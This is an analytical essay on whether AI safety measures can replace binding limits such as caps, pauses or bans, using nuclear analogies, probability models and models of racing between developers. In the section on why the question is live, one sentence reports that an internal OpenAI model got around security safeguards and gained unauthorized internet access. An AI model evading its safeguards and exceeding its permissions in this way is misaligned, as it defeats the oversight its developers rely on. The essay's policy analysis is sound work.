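# Interim safety measures and binding limits on dangerous technologies: whether one can replace the other

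## Reducing the risk of an activity and limiting the activity

A hotline between two nuclear powers lets their leaders talk within minutes, which lowers the chance that a false alarm or a misread military exercise ends in war. The hotline leaves both arsenals intact, whereas a treaty under which both states dismantle warheads reduces the number they could launch, even if their leaders communicate badly. With most dangerous technologies, governments and developers can likewise make the activity safer while it continues or restrict the activity itself. In practice, they often work on safety while they argue about restrictions. The dispute is over whether the safety work makes a restriction unnecessary, delays it, or prepares the way for it.

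Diplomats have disagreed for years about what counts as reducing nuclear risk. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a compendium from the UN's disarmament research institute, Opatowski (2026) collected states' risk reduction proposals from 2015 to 2024 and found no common understanding of the term. Some states count only a narrow set of arms control tools, while others include nuclear-weapon-free zones and cuts in stockpiles. Opatowski lists hotlines among the tools for preventing and managing crises, and says that only eliminating the weapons would eliminate the risk. Two governments can therefore both favor "risk reduction" but want quite different policies, such as setting up a hotline or scrapping warheads.

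### What a measure does, whether it binds, and how long it should last

Three questions about a measure have separate answers, and debates about dangerous technologies often merge them.

A risk-reduction measure makes harm from an activity less likely or less severe while the activity continues. A limit, such as a cap, pause or ban, restricts how much of the activity people may do, how fast, or whether they may do it at all. The two sometimes overlap, because limits also reduce risk, which is usually why people want them, and a safety standard that nobody can meet stops an activity as surely as a ban does. A fairly good way to tell them apart is that a developer that takes every precaution can carry on under a risk-reduction measure but must still slow down or stop under a limit.

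The test classifies one proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, more clearly than another. He wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Even careful developers would have to wait, so this is a limit on speed. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent gains in safety. This is more of a hybrid, because developers whose safety work keeps pace would not be blocked, and whether the rule slows anyone down depends on how demanding the safety condition is.

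Whether a measure is binding does not depend on whether it reduces the risk of an activity or limits the activity. A measure is binding if law or treaty requires it and a breach has consequences; otherwise it is voluntary. A measure can be voluntary even when a government is involved. For example, Fortune (2026) reported on a US presidential directive on frontier AI that amounted to voluntary collaboration with participating companies.

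An interim measure is meant to serve until a stronger or permanent arrangement is in place, but it may stay for decades if that arrangement never arrives. Interim measures can also be strict. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday set out a plan for a mandatory stop of perhaps ten years on the training of new frontier models. Though temporary, this would be about as strict a limit as anyone has proposed for AI.

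### The AI terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one. Developers train a model by running a program that processes a very large amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its foundational abilities, as the longest and most expensive part of training. Further training shapes how the model behaves, including its alignment, which is how far it pursues the aims its developers intend.

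Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A rule can therefore stop training and still allow inference. The ten-year plan relies on this distinction. Holliday told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make chips that are practical only for running existing ones. People would keep the AI they have but would have to wait for anything better.

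Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which is the amount of calculation that a set of chips performs. Compute is attractive to regulate because training a frontier model takes data centers full of specialized chips, and a handful of companies dominate much of the supply chain. But compute is only a proxy for danger, which ultimately depends on what the model can do. This is presumably part of the appeal of the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers to caps on compute.

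A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Passing is better evidence of what a model can do than failing is of what it can't, because the testers may not have drawn out an ability the model has. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wants to set thresholds by combining evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

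Developers use evaluation results to apply their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. If a test indicates that a model has reached a given level, the developer must put in place the safeguards for that level. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has a separate framework, written for a California law, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

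### Four combinations

Leaving aside how long it lasts, a measure can either reduce the risk of an activity or limit the activity, and it may or may not be binding. AI has examples of three of these four combinations, and there are proposals for the fourth.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-reduction measure | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers (2025) |
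| Limit | Anthropic's delay of its next large training run (November 2026) | A treaty ban on training new frontier models (proposals only) |

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord, which calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments applied the standard that American law sets for that committee's agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" act. The negotiator argues that any government lawyer would strike both words, because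 nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

A law can be binding without limiting the activity it regulates. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework, among other duties, but it does not limit how capable their models may be or how quickly they may train new ones.

Anthropic's delay is the reverse case. UA.News reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, and that Amodei warned it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports a second self-imposed limit, a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones. Although nobody outside Anthropic can enforce either step, and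 Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, both limit the activity while they last.

People on both sides tend to overlook some of the options in this table. Those who conclude from a broken voluntary pledge that only a ban will work overlook binding safety rules. Those who think a treaty is out of reach have not shown that voluntary safety pledges are the only option left. OpenAI and Amodei published competing proposals within hours of each other on November 30, 2026, and both included limits. According to Diario TI, the main difference is who decides, with OpenAI relying on agreement among laboratories and Amodei on the law. OpenAI's essay does not name anyone to verify the limits or set a penalty for exceeding them.

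### Substitute, complement, stepping stone, obstacle

A risk-reduction measure is a substitute for a limit if it achieves the limit's purpose well enough to make the limit unnecessary. It is a complement if the two together achieve more than either alone. It is a stepping stone if adopting it makes a later limit more likely or easier to operate, and an obstacle if adopting it makes the limit less likely or delays it.

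Amodei comes close to the substitution view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", believes that developers can build AI safely, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. But in the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he treated a limit on speed and better safeguards as complements, arguing that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The critic thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. His disagreement with Amodei is mostly about future models, for which he complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful operation will be enough.

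In June, Amodei asked for immediate mandatory testing as a first step and said that more aggressive regulation might be necessary if AI systems became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The White House Accord also allows for later regulation. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, though a law with the same content would still be a risk-reduction measure. In the nuclear debate, Opatowski found that some states described risk reduction as an interim solution that can prepare the ground for disarmament, while others worried that it would distract from disarmament or replace it.

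That worry is about pre-emption, in which adopting a weaker measure makes a stronger one less likely. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for a federal law displacing state laws. A weak federal AI act could pre-empt in both senses by barring stricter state acts, which is why Amodei wants any federal bill mainly to set minimum standards that states may exceed. Usually, though, pre-emption would work through politics, for instance because legislators feel they have dealt with the problem.

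"Substitute" and "complement" are claims about how a safety measure affects risk, while "stepping stone" and "obstacle" are claims about what people will do next. One measure can have a label of each kind. Outside evaluators inside AI companies might make a later limit easier to verify, but they might also reassure legislators so much that they never pass one. Obstacles matter only where substitution fails, because if a safety measure reduces risk as much as the limit would, falling support for the limit does not increase risk.

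### When a risk-reduction measure could replace a limit

Safety measures can replace a limit on an activity only if they last as long as the activity does and keep the residual risk (the risk that remains with the measures in place) acceptable throughout.

Reducing a risk to an acceptable level is harder than it sounds. The acceptable level is a matter of judgment, and the people who profit from an activity may set it higher than the people who would suffer from an accident. The period also matters, because a risk that is very small in any one year may be much larger over a century. The activity may also change while the measure is in place. A missile in a silo stays roughly the same from year to year, but safeguards that suffice for one frontier model may not suffice for its successor.

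A safety measure has to last, but a company can drop a voluntary measure when its interests change, and a legislature can repeal a law. The measure also has to cover everyone whose activity is dangerous. Diario TI reports that Amodei argues self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. OpenAI similarly complains that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same.

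If a safety measure fails this test, that alone does not justify a limit. Limits also leave some risk, since states cheat, treaties lapse and pauses end. A fair comparison considers how the safety measure and the limit would each work in practice, including the chance that no enforceable limit is available. It should also consider Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible, and the objection that he has judged feasibility only for a pause that leaves out China.

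### Why the question is live in December 2026

Lotz reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. By the end of November the company was arguing, in *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft have also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, while the White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to suit the firms they cover. The US government has moved some way from the hands-off policy of 2025 that Arms Control Association's *U.S.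 Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes, but so far it has chosen safety measures. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus notes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Probability models convert a yearly risk into a risk over a long period. They can show how low the hazard rate (the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before) would have to stay, and for how long, before a safety measure could replace a limit. But the hazard rate is an input to these models, and people have to estimate it by judgment because there have been too few nuclear wars or AI catastrophes to calculate it from past events.

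Such models usually hold behavior fixed, but behavior may well change when an activity becomes safer. More participants may join, or rivals may go faster. Models of competition show the conditions under which this happens, but only observation can show whether real AI companies meet them.

Experiments and surveys can test for pre-emption fairly directly. Researchers can tell some respondents about a weaker measure, tell others nothing, and compare how much each group supports a stronger one. If respondents are assigned at random, the cause of any difference is clear. But answering a questionnaire is very different from voting in a legislature, and an effect that appears within minutes may fade. Statistical studies examine real rules and real outcomes, but the causes are hard to isolate, usually because of selection. Governments and firms tend to accept binding rules that they already expected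 to follow, so good compliance may depend more on which parties signed than on the rules themselves.

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of safety measures, caps and bans existing side by side, and historians can trace their order and the reasons negotiators gave for them. However, this is only one history, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 could be due to the measures or to luck. Other technologies provide more cases, but they are harder to compare because a laboratory is easier to hide than a missile silo and some dangerous products have far more customers than others.

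The evidence from AI itself is the most direct but also the most limited. Its safety rules are only a few years old, companies report much of the record themselves, and the technology changes between observations. Researchers can check whether a company followed a rule, but they cannot yet observe whether the rule will keep residual risk acceptable over the decades the activity might continue. For binding limits on frontier training, they have only proposals to examine.

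## Probability models: how much safety a lower risk buys

Suppose the hazard rate is p in every year. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. At 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is therefore 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.5% a year it is 39%, and at 0.1% a year it is 9.5%.

Halving a 1% annual hazard rate removes less than half of the risk over a century, and over 500 years it lowers the risk only from 99% to 92%. It also doubles the average wait for a catastrophe from 100 years to 200, which would matter a lot to people alive today. But if the activity goes on indefinitely, a safety measure that leaves a constant hazard rate, however low, only postpones the catastrophe.

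The chance of surviving for ever stays above zero only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total. A hazard rate that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year adds up to 10%, which gives about a 90% chance of surviving for ever. If the rate stops falling at any level above zero, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain eventually, though it may be extremely far off. The total is also infinite if the hazard is 1% in year one, half that in year two, a third of it in year three and so on, yet the chance of surviving a million years is about 87%. For a choice between safety rules and a ban, the risk over a decade or a century probably matters more than whether the total is finite.

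### Estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba, and multiplied the probabilities of four steps along it. Hellman (2012) explains the method in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

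Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and the American missile defense plans for Eastern Europe. That gives 6% a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a Cuban crisis, so he multiplied by a third and got 2% a year. He had no frequency data for the next step, from a crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon. Participants in the 1962 crisis had put the odds of war anywhere from about 1% to 50%. Hellman used 10% to 50%, discounting the optimists partly because they had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. The last step was from first use to full-scale war.

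In his summary of the analysis, Hellman puts the risk of war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which works out to 2% to 39% over a century. He calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war except a crisis like the one over Cuba. The range is wide because he had only opinions to go on for some of the steps.

Hellman later preferred a rougher argument, which he gives in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). He reasons that a risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of surviving sixty years of mutual deterrence would have been less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1%, or roughly 0.3% to 3%, which gives a 26% to 95% chance of nuclear war over a century. The argument against 10% is much stronger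 than the argument against 0.1%, since sixty years without nuclear war would be unsurprising at either 1% or 0.1%. To rule out 0.1%, Hellman relies on his own judgment and on an informal poll of about 1,000 people, most of whom agreed with him.

Hellman also knows that the hazard rate has not been constant. It peaked in October 1962 and rose again during the wars in Georgia and Ukraine. He uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. This has little effect on an estimate of total risk, but it hides when safety measures reduce that risk. If most of the risk falls in a few crises, a hotline could remove much of it while making no difference in ordinary years.

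Hellman asks the committee to decide both how large the risk is and what level of risk is acceptable. He suggests that a probability unacceptable over a century might be acceptable over a decade. This supports interim measures, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, which a government might accept while it negotiates something better. If the negotiations fail and the measure stays for a century, the government will have accepted a risk of nearly 10%. For comparison, Hellman puts the rate of catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear power plant below 0.0001% a year.

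### When the risk grows

With AI, the hazard rate may rise as models become more capable. Suppose it starts at h and doubles every d years, so that after t years it is h × 2^(t/d). A safety measure that divides the hazard by k leaves h × 2^(t/d) / k, which equals h × 2^((t − d × log2(k))/d). This is the original curve shifted later by d × log2(k) years, where log2(k) is the number of halvings needed to divide by k. A fourfold cut is two halvings, so it delays the curve by two doubling times, while a thousandfold cut delays it by only about ten.

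The table below gives the chance of a catastrophe within ten years if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year. The figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and nobody has measured a doubling time for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

| Response | Hazard doubles every year | Hazard doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 72% | 2.0% |
| Fourfold cut in the hazard | 23% | 0.5% |
| Growth at half speed | 7% | 1.4% |
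| Hazard frozen at its first-year level | 1% | 1.0% |

If the hazard doubles every year, the fourfold cut greatly reduces the risk over ten years, but the risk still reaches 72% two years later than it would have without the cut. A freeze reduces the risk far more. If the hazard doubles every five years, the cut works better than the freeze, because the hazard takes ten years to return to its original level.

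The result therefore depends mainly on the doubling time and less on the starting hazard. Making the starting hazard ten times higher brings the whole schedule forward by only a little over three doubling times. Much of the disagreement about whether safeguards are enough for AI may be about how fast the danger is growing, even if people argue about how good the safeguards are.

The table also assumes that the safeguards never improve. If developers could make them twice as effective every year, the residual hazard would stay flat even if the underlying danger doubled every year, and the safeguards would do as well as a freeze. The substitution view is therefore consistent with the arithmetic, but only under the demanding condition that safety improves as fast as the danger grows, for as long as it grows.

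Slowing growth makes this condition easier to meet. When the doubling time goes from one year to two, the same fourfold cut gains four years instead of two. Together, the two measures reduce the ten-year risk to about 2%, compared with 23% for the cut alone and 7% for the slowdown alone. This arithmetic supports treating safeguards and a limit on speed as complements, as Amodei did in September.

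The same illustration roughly shows how strong pre-emption would have to be for the fourfold cut to do more harm than good. Suppose that, in the yearly-doubling case, governments either adopt a freeze at once, which leaves a risk of 1%, or never adopt one, which leaves 72% without the cut and 23% with it. The cut then raises the overall risk only if it more than triples the chance that there is no freeze. If the freeze had an 80% chance of adoption without the cut, the cut would have to push that below about 37%. If the freeze had less than about a two-thirds chance, the cut would lower the overall risk even if it ruled out a freeze entirely.

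The case for the cut weakens over a longer period. After twelve years, the risk of catastrophe is 72% with the cut and 100% without it, so raising the chance of no freeze by about two-fifths would cancel the gain. A weak measure is therefore easier to defend when a limit is unlikely anyway or when the period is short.

### When a halt prolongs other dangers

A freeze on one activity can also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain state, from transition risks, which come from moving to a new one. The danger of an asteroid strike is a state risk, because it adds up for as long as people have no way to deflect asteroids. The danger that the first use of a new technology goes wrong is a transition risk, and waiting does not by itself add to it.

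Suppose other dangers pose a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and a new technology would end them but poses a one-time 5% risk of catastrophe when it arrives. A ten-year halt adds about 2% of risk from the other dangers, so it lowers the total risk only if the delay brings the technology's own risk below about 3%. If nobody uses the ten years to make the transition safer, the halt increases the total risk. If the technology would not have reduced the other dangers, the halt does not add this 2%.

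The most developed argument of this kind is in *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The risk people bear at each level of technology is then the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time spent there, so moving through the level twice as fast halves the risk.

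Growth at half speed looks much worse when counted this way. With the yearly doubling in the table, it reduced the ten-year risk from 72% to 7%. But over the twenty years the slower path takes to reach the technology that full speed would reach in ten, the risk is 97%. A slowdown lowers the risk over a fixed period but raises it over a fixed amount of progress, unless people use the extra time to make each level of technology safer.

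Stopping for good is worse still in this model, because the hazard stays above zero forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924 over and over. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but each repeat would include the nuclear standoffs of the following century, and with enough repeats one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

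All this gives a reason for moving faster only if danger eventually falls. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom had both noted informally that slowing down can prolong a risky state. The idea that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" is associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, and Ord and the philosopher Derek Parfit have explored its implications for the long-term future. Reducing risk now protects a very long future if safety lies ahead, but only delays humanity's end if the hazard never falls. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it well.

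In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model, people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls towards zero, which makes long-run survival possible. If the value of extra consumption falls too slowly, catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. In an earlier solo draft, Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if growth greatly increases risk and the returns to research diminish quickly.

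In their main simulation, the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A modest change in how well governments regulate could easily outweigh this effect.

The result also may not apply to a halt in AI, because the simulation models a leap in all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that favoring vaccine research over research that helps people engineer pathogens may well lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. A halt on training frontier models would be similarly selective. It would leave most other research alone, although that research would lose any help new models might have provided.

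The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each advance carries a fixed risk, however quickly the advances come. Speed then makes no difference to total risk, and stopping before the dangerous advances is safest. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, faster progress can increase the risk. Many worries about AI seem to be about the risk of development, since they concern what happens when developers first build a system they cannot control. But copies of that system may remain dangerous for years, so AI could easily involve both kinds of risk.

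In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high. They say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies, and part of their case for growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. They also assume in much of the analysis that governments choose the best safety policy, and warn that bad policy could reverse the conclusion. A business blog post, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), goes well beyond the paper when it takes their conclusion to dismantle much of the case for pausing technology.

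A commenter in a forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, raises the simpler objection that if the present risk is low and the coming peak is very high, stopping might be better than advancing through the peak. This partly depends on how far ahead one looks. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a world that stopped advancing would take about 430 years to reach the 35% total risk that the simulated future faces over all time. Someone concerned with the next century could reasonably prefer to stop, even though stopping permanently makes catastrophe certain eventually.

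The economic argument also leaves out rivalry. In a 2019 thread titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on the early draft wrote that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a society becomes. If so, growing wealth may not lower the hazard rate, because each country would still be afraid to spend less on weapons than its rivals.

### How far anyone can estimate the risk from AI

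Hellman could count crises when modeling the risk of nuclear war. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a literature review and a workshop with 22 experts, found few comparable foundations for modeling AI risk. The paper concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; and some cases of people losing control of an AI system.

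Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the ways parts can fail and multiplying probabilities along each path. This works when they can identify most failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings, so any list of failures will be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk, as Hellman's did.

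The data are poor too. Capability tests can indicate that a model has a dangerous ability, but they don't reliably predict how often people will use it or how much harm will follow. Incident records often omit whether AI played a part. Researchers fill the gaps with expert judgment, but few experts know both the field at risk and how AI systems work. There are no past cases of loss of control to compare with.

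Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can also give the wrong answer when the steps are related. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modeling every relationship soon becomes impractical, since ten quantities have 45 possible pairs. Most of these probability models also describe a single point in time, while attackers, defenders and the AI systems themselves change from month to month.

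The models are still useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may disagree about the expected damage and still rank the same measures in the same order. A lower bound on the risk may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to install first. To show that safeguards make a limit unnecessary, however, someone would need an upper bound, meaning a credible argument that the residual risk is no higher than some acceptable figure. This is the kind of estimate that current methods are least able to give. A lower bound can support the case for a limit, because if even the lower bound is unacceptable, the safeguards have failed.

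### Prohibition whatever the estimate

Some people think certain risks require prohibition, whatever their estimated probability. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than something to manage. The EU's AI Act applies the same principle by prohibiting some AI systems outright, and campaigners have called for international "red lines" for AI.

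One argument for this position is that the estimates are weak. If nobody can tell a hazard rate of 0.1% from one of 10%, developers cannot show that continuing is safe, and perhaps those who want to continue should bear the burden of proof. This is a strong argument against relying on a low risk estimate, but a halt can prolong other dangers, and estimates of those are also uncertain.

A different, moral argument is that nobody has the right to expose everyone else to a chance of extinction without their consent, whatever the odds. Better data would not refute this. But almost any activity has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so defenders of the argument need to say how small a chance is small enough to ignore. Applying that threshold again requires an estimate of the risk, although it could be a much cruder one.

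The usual reply to both arguments is that a ban leaves some risk too. Bostrom has argued that if a technology would destroy civilization by default, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to monitor and control its citizens. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes this passage as a warning about political liberty. Real bans are likely to fall well short of Bostrom's standard. If a ban had a 2% chance each year of collapsing or of missing a serious violation, the chance of at least one such failure within thirty years would be about 45%. A failure need not lead to a catastrophe, but it could allow development of the banned technology to resume.

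Supporters of a ban can answer that laws against murder remain justified even though murders continue. That seems a sound defense of having the rule. But to judge whether a ban that some violate leaves people in less danger than strict safety rules that almost everyone follows, governments still have to compare the risks, however roughly. The analogy also doesn't help them decide what to do while they negotiate the ban, when the activity continues and only risk-reduction measures can make it less dangerous.

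## Models of competition: how safety measures change behaviour

A safety measure may reduce risk by less than it would if behaviour stayed the same, because people take more risks in response or competitors trade the extra safety for speed. Firms may also adopt a safety measure to prevent a law, or promise a limit that they will not want to keep when the time comes.

### Risk compensation

Total risk is the amount of an activity multiplied by the risk per unit. If a safety measure halves the risk per unit, total risk falls only if the activity less than doubles. *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook from LibreTexts, reports that US road deaths per 100 million miles fell by about a third between 1994 and 2017. Total deaths barely changed, from 36,254 in 1994 to 36,650 in 2018, because people drove many more miles. Most of the extra driving presumably had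 causes other than safety measures, such as a growing population. Risk compensation includes only the changes in behaviour that the safety measure itself causes, which can be more aggressive driving as well as more driving.

In the textbook's model, a driver wants both to drive intensively and to avoid accidents. With the simplest preferences, the driver accepts the same accident risk however safe the car is. If the car becomes twice as safe, the driver drives twice as intensively, gaining speed but no reduction in risk. An engineer who assumed unchanged driving would have expected the risk to halve. With other preferences, the driver offsets only part of the safety gain, so the size of the effect can only be determined from data.

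The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the law requiring safety devices in American cars had not reduced highway deaths, although engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. He gave two reasons: some buyers would have wanted safer cars anyway, and drivers responded to the devices. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he suggested that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them. His data over time, though not his cross-section data, suggested that the rules saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

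Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that several researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and federal design standards. Those reductions don't refute Peltzman by themselves, because he thought drivers were shifting the danger to people outside the car, so a better test is whether the safer cars hit more pedestrians. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, studied 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, allowing for the type and age of each vehicle. Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths. People who bought the regulated cars may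 have driven differently for other reasons, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit. According to LibreTexts, later work confirms that drivers offset some of the benefit and disagrees about how much.

A driver who speeds may die in a crash, which limits how much extra risk most drivers want. An AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe it caused, and it has rivals to beat. Both are reasons to expect more risk compensation in AI than on the roads.

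### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can compensate for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

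Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

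The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case where μ = 1.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more teams and more enmity between them. Information also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close, has a reason to skimp on safety. Risk falls as μ rises, because skimping on safety then gives less of an advantage.

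This model leaves out improvements in safety technology, which Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and their co-authors have studied in several related models. In the one that *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarizes, developers split their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), Trager, Bova and colleagues asked whether safety breakthroughs always make AI systems safer.

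The risk of disaster can deter developers from choosing a more powerful system, even when it would improve their chances of winning the market. In a simple example, two developers each choose between a cautious system with a 5% chance of disaster and a powerful one with a 40% chance. A disaster from either system ruins both developers. If there is no disaster, developers with the same type of system are equally likely to win the market, while a developer with the powerful system has a 65% chance of beating one with the cautious system. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. When both are cautious, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.45. A developer that switched alone to the powerful system could expect 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 0.37, so neither switches.

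Now suppose a breakthrough halves both risks, to 2.5% for the cautious system and 20% for the powerful one. If the rival stays cautious, a developer's payoff is 0.48 for staying cautious and 0.51 for switching. If the rival switches, the payoffs are 0.27 and 0.32. Both developers therefore build the powerful system, which raises the total risk from about 10% before the breakthrough to 36% and leaves both worse off than before. For the total risk to return to its original level while both build the powerful system, the breakthrough would have to cut that system's risk eightfold instead of twofold.

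But if the powerful system won 85% of the time, both developers would have built it from the start, and the same breakthrough would have lowered the total risk from 64% to 36%. In this example, safety improvements work best when developers are already as reckless as they can be. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reports a similar result from the model by Trager and his co-authors. Developers who are close to the limit of achievable performance can gain little more by sacrificing safety, so better safety reduces risk. But those who have been holding back can use the improvement to move to more powerful systems, and competition may erase the whole benefit.

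The example exaggerates the danger because its developers can only switch between two very different systems. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice. Such a rise requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for determining who wins.

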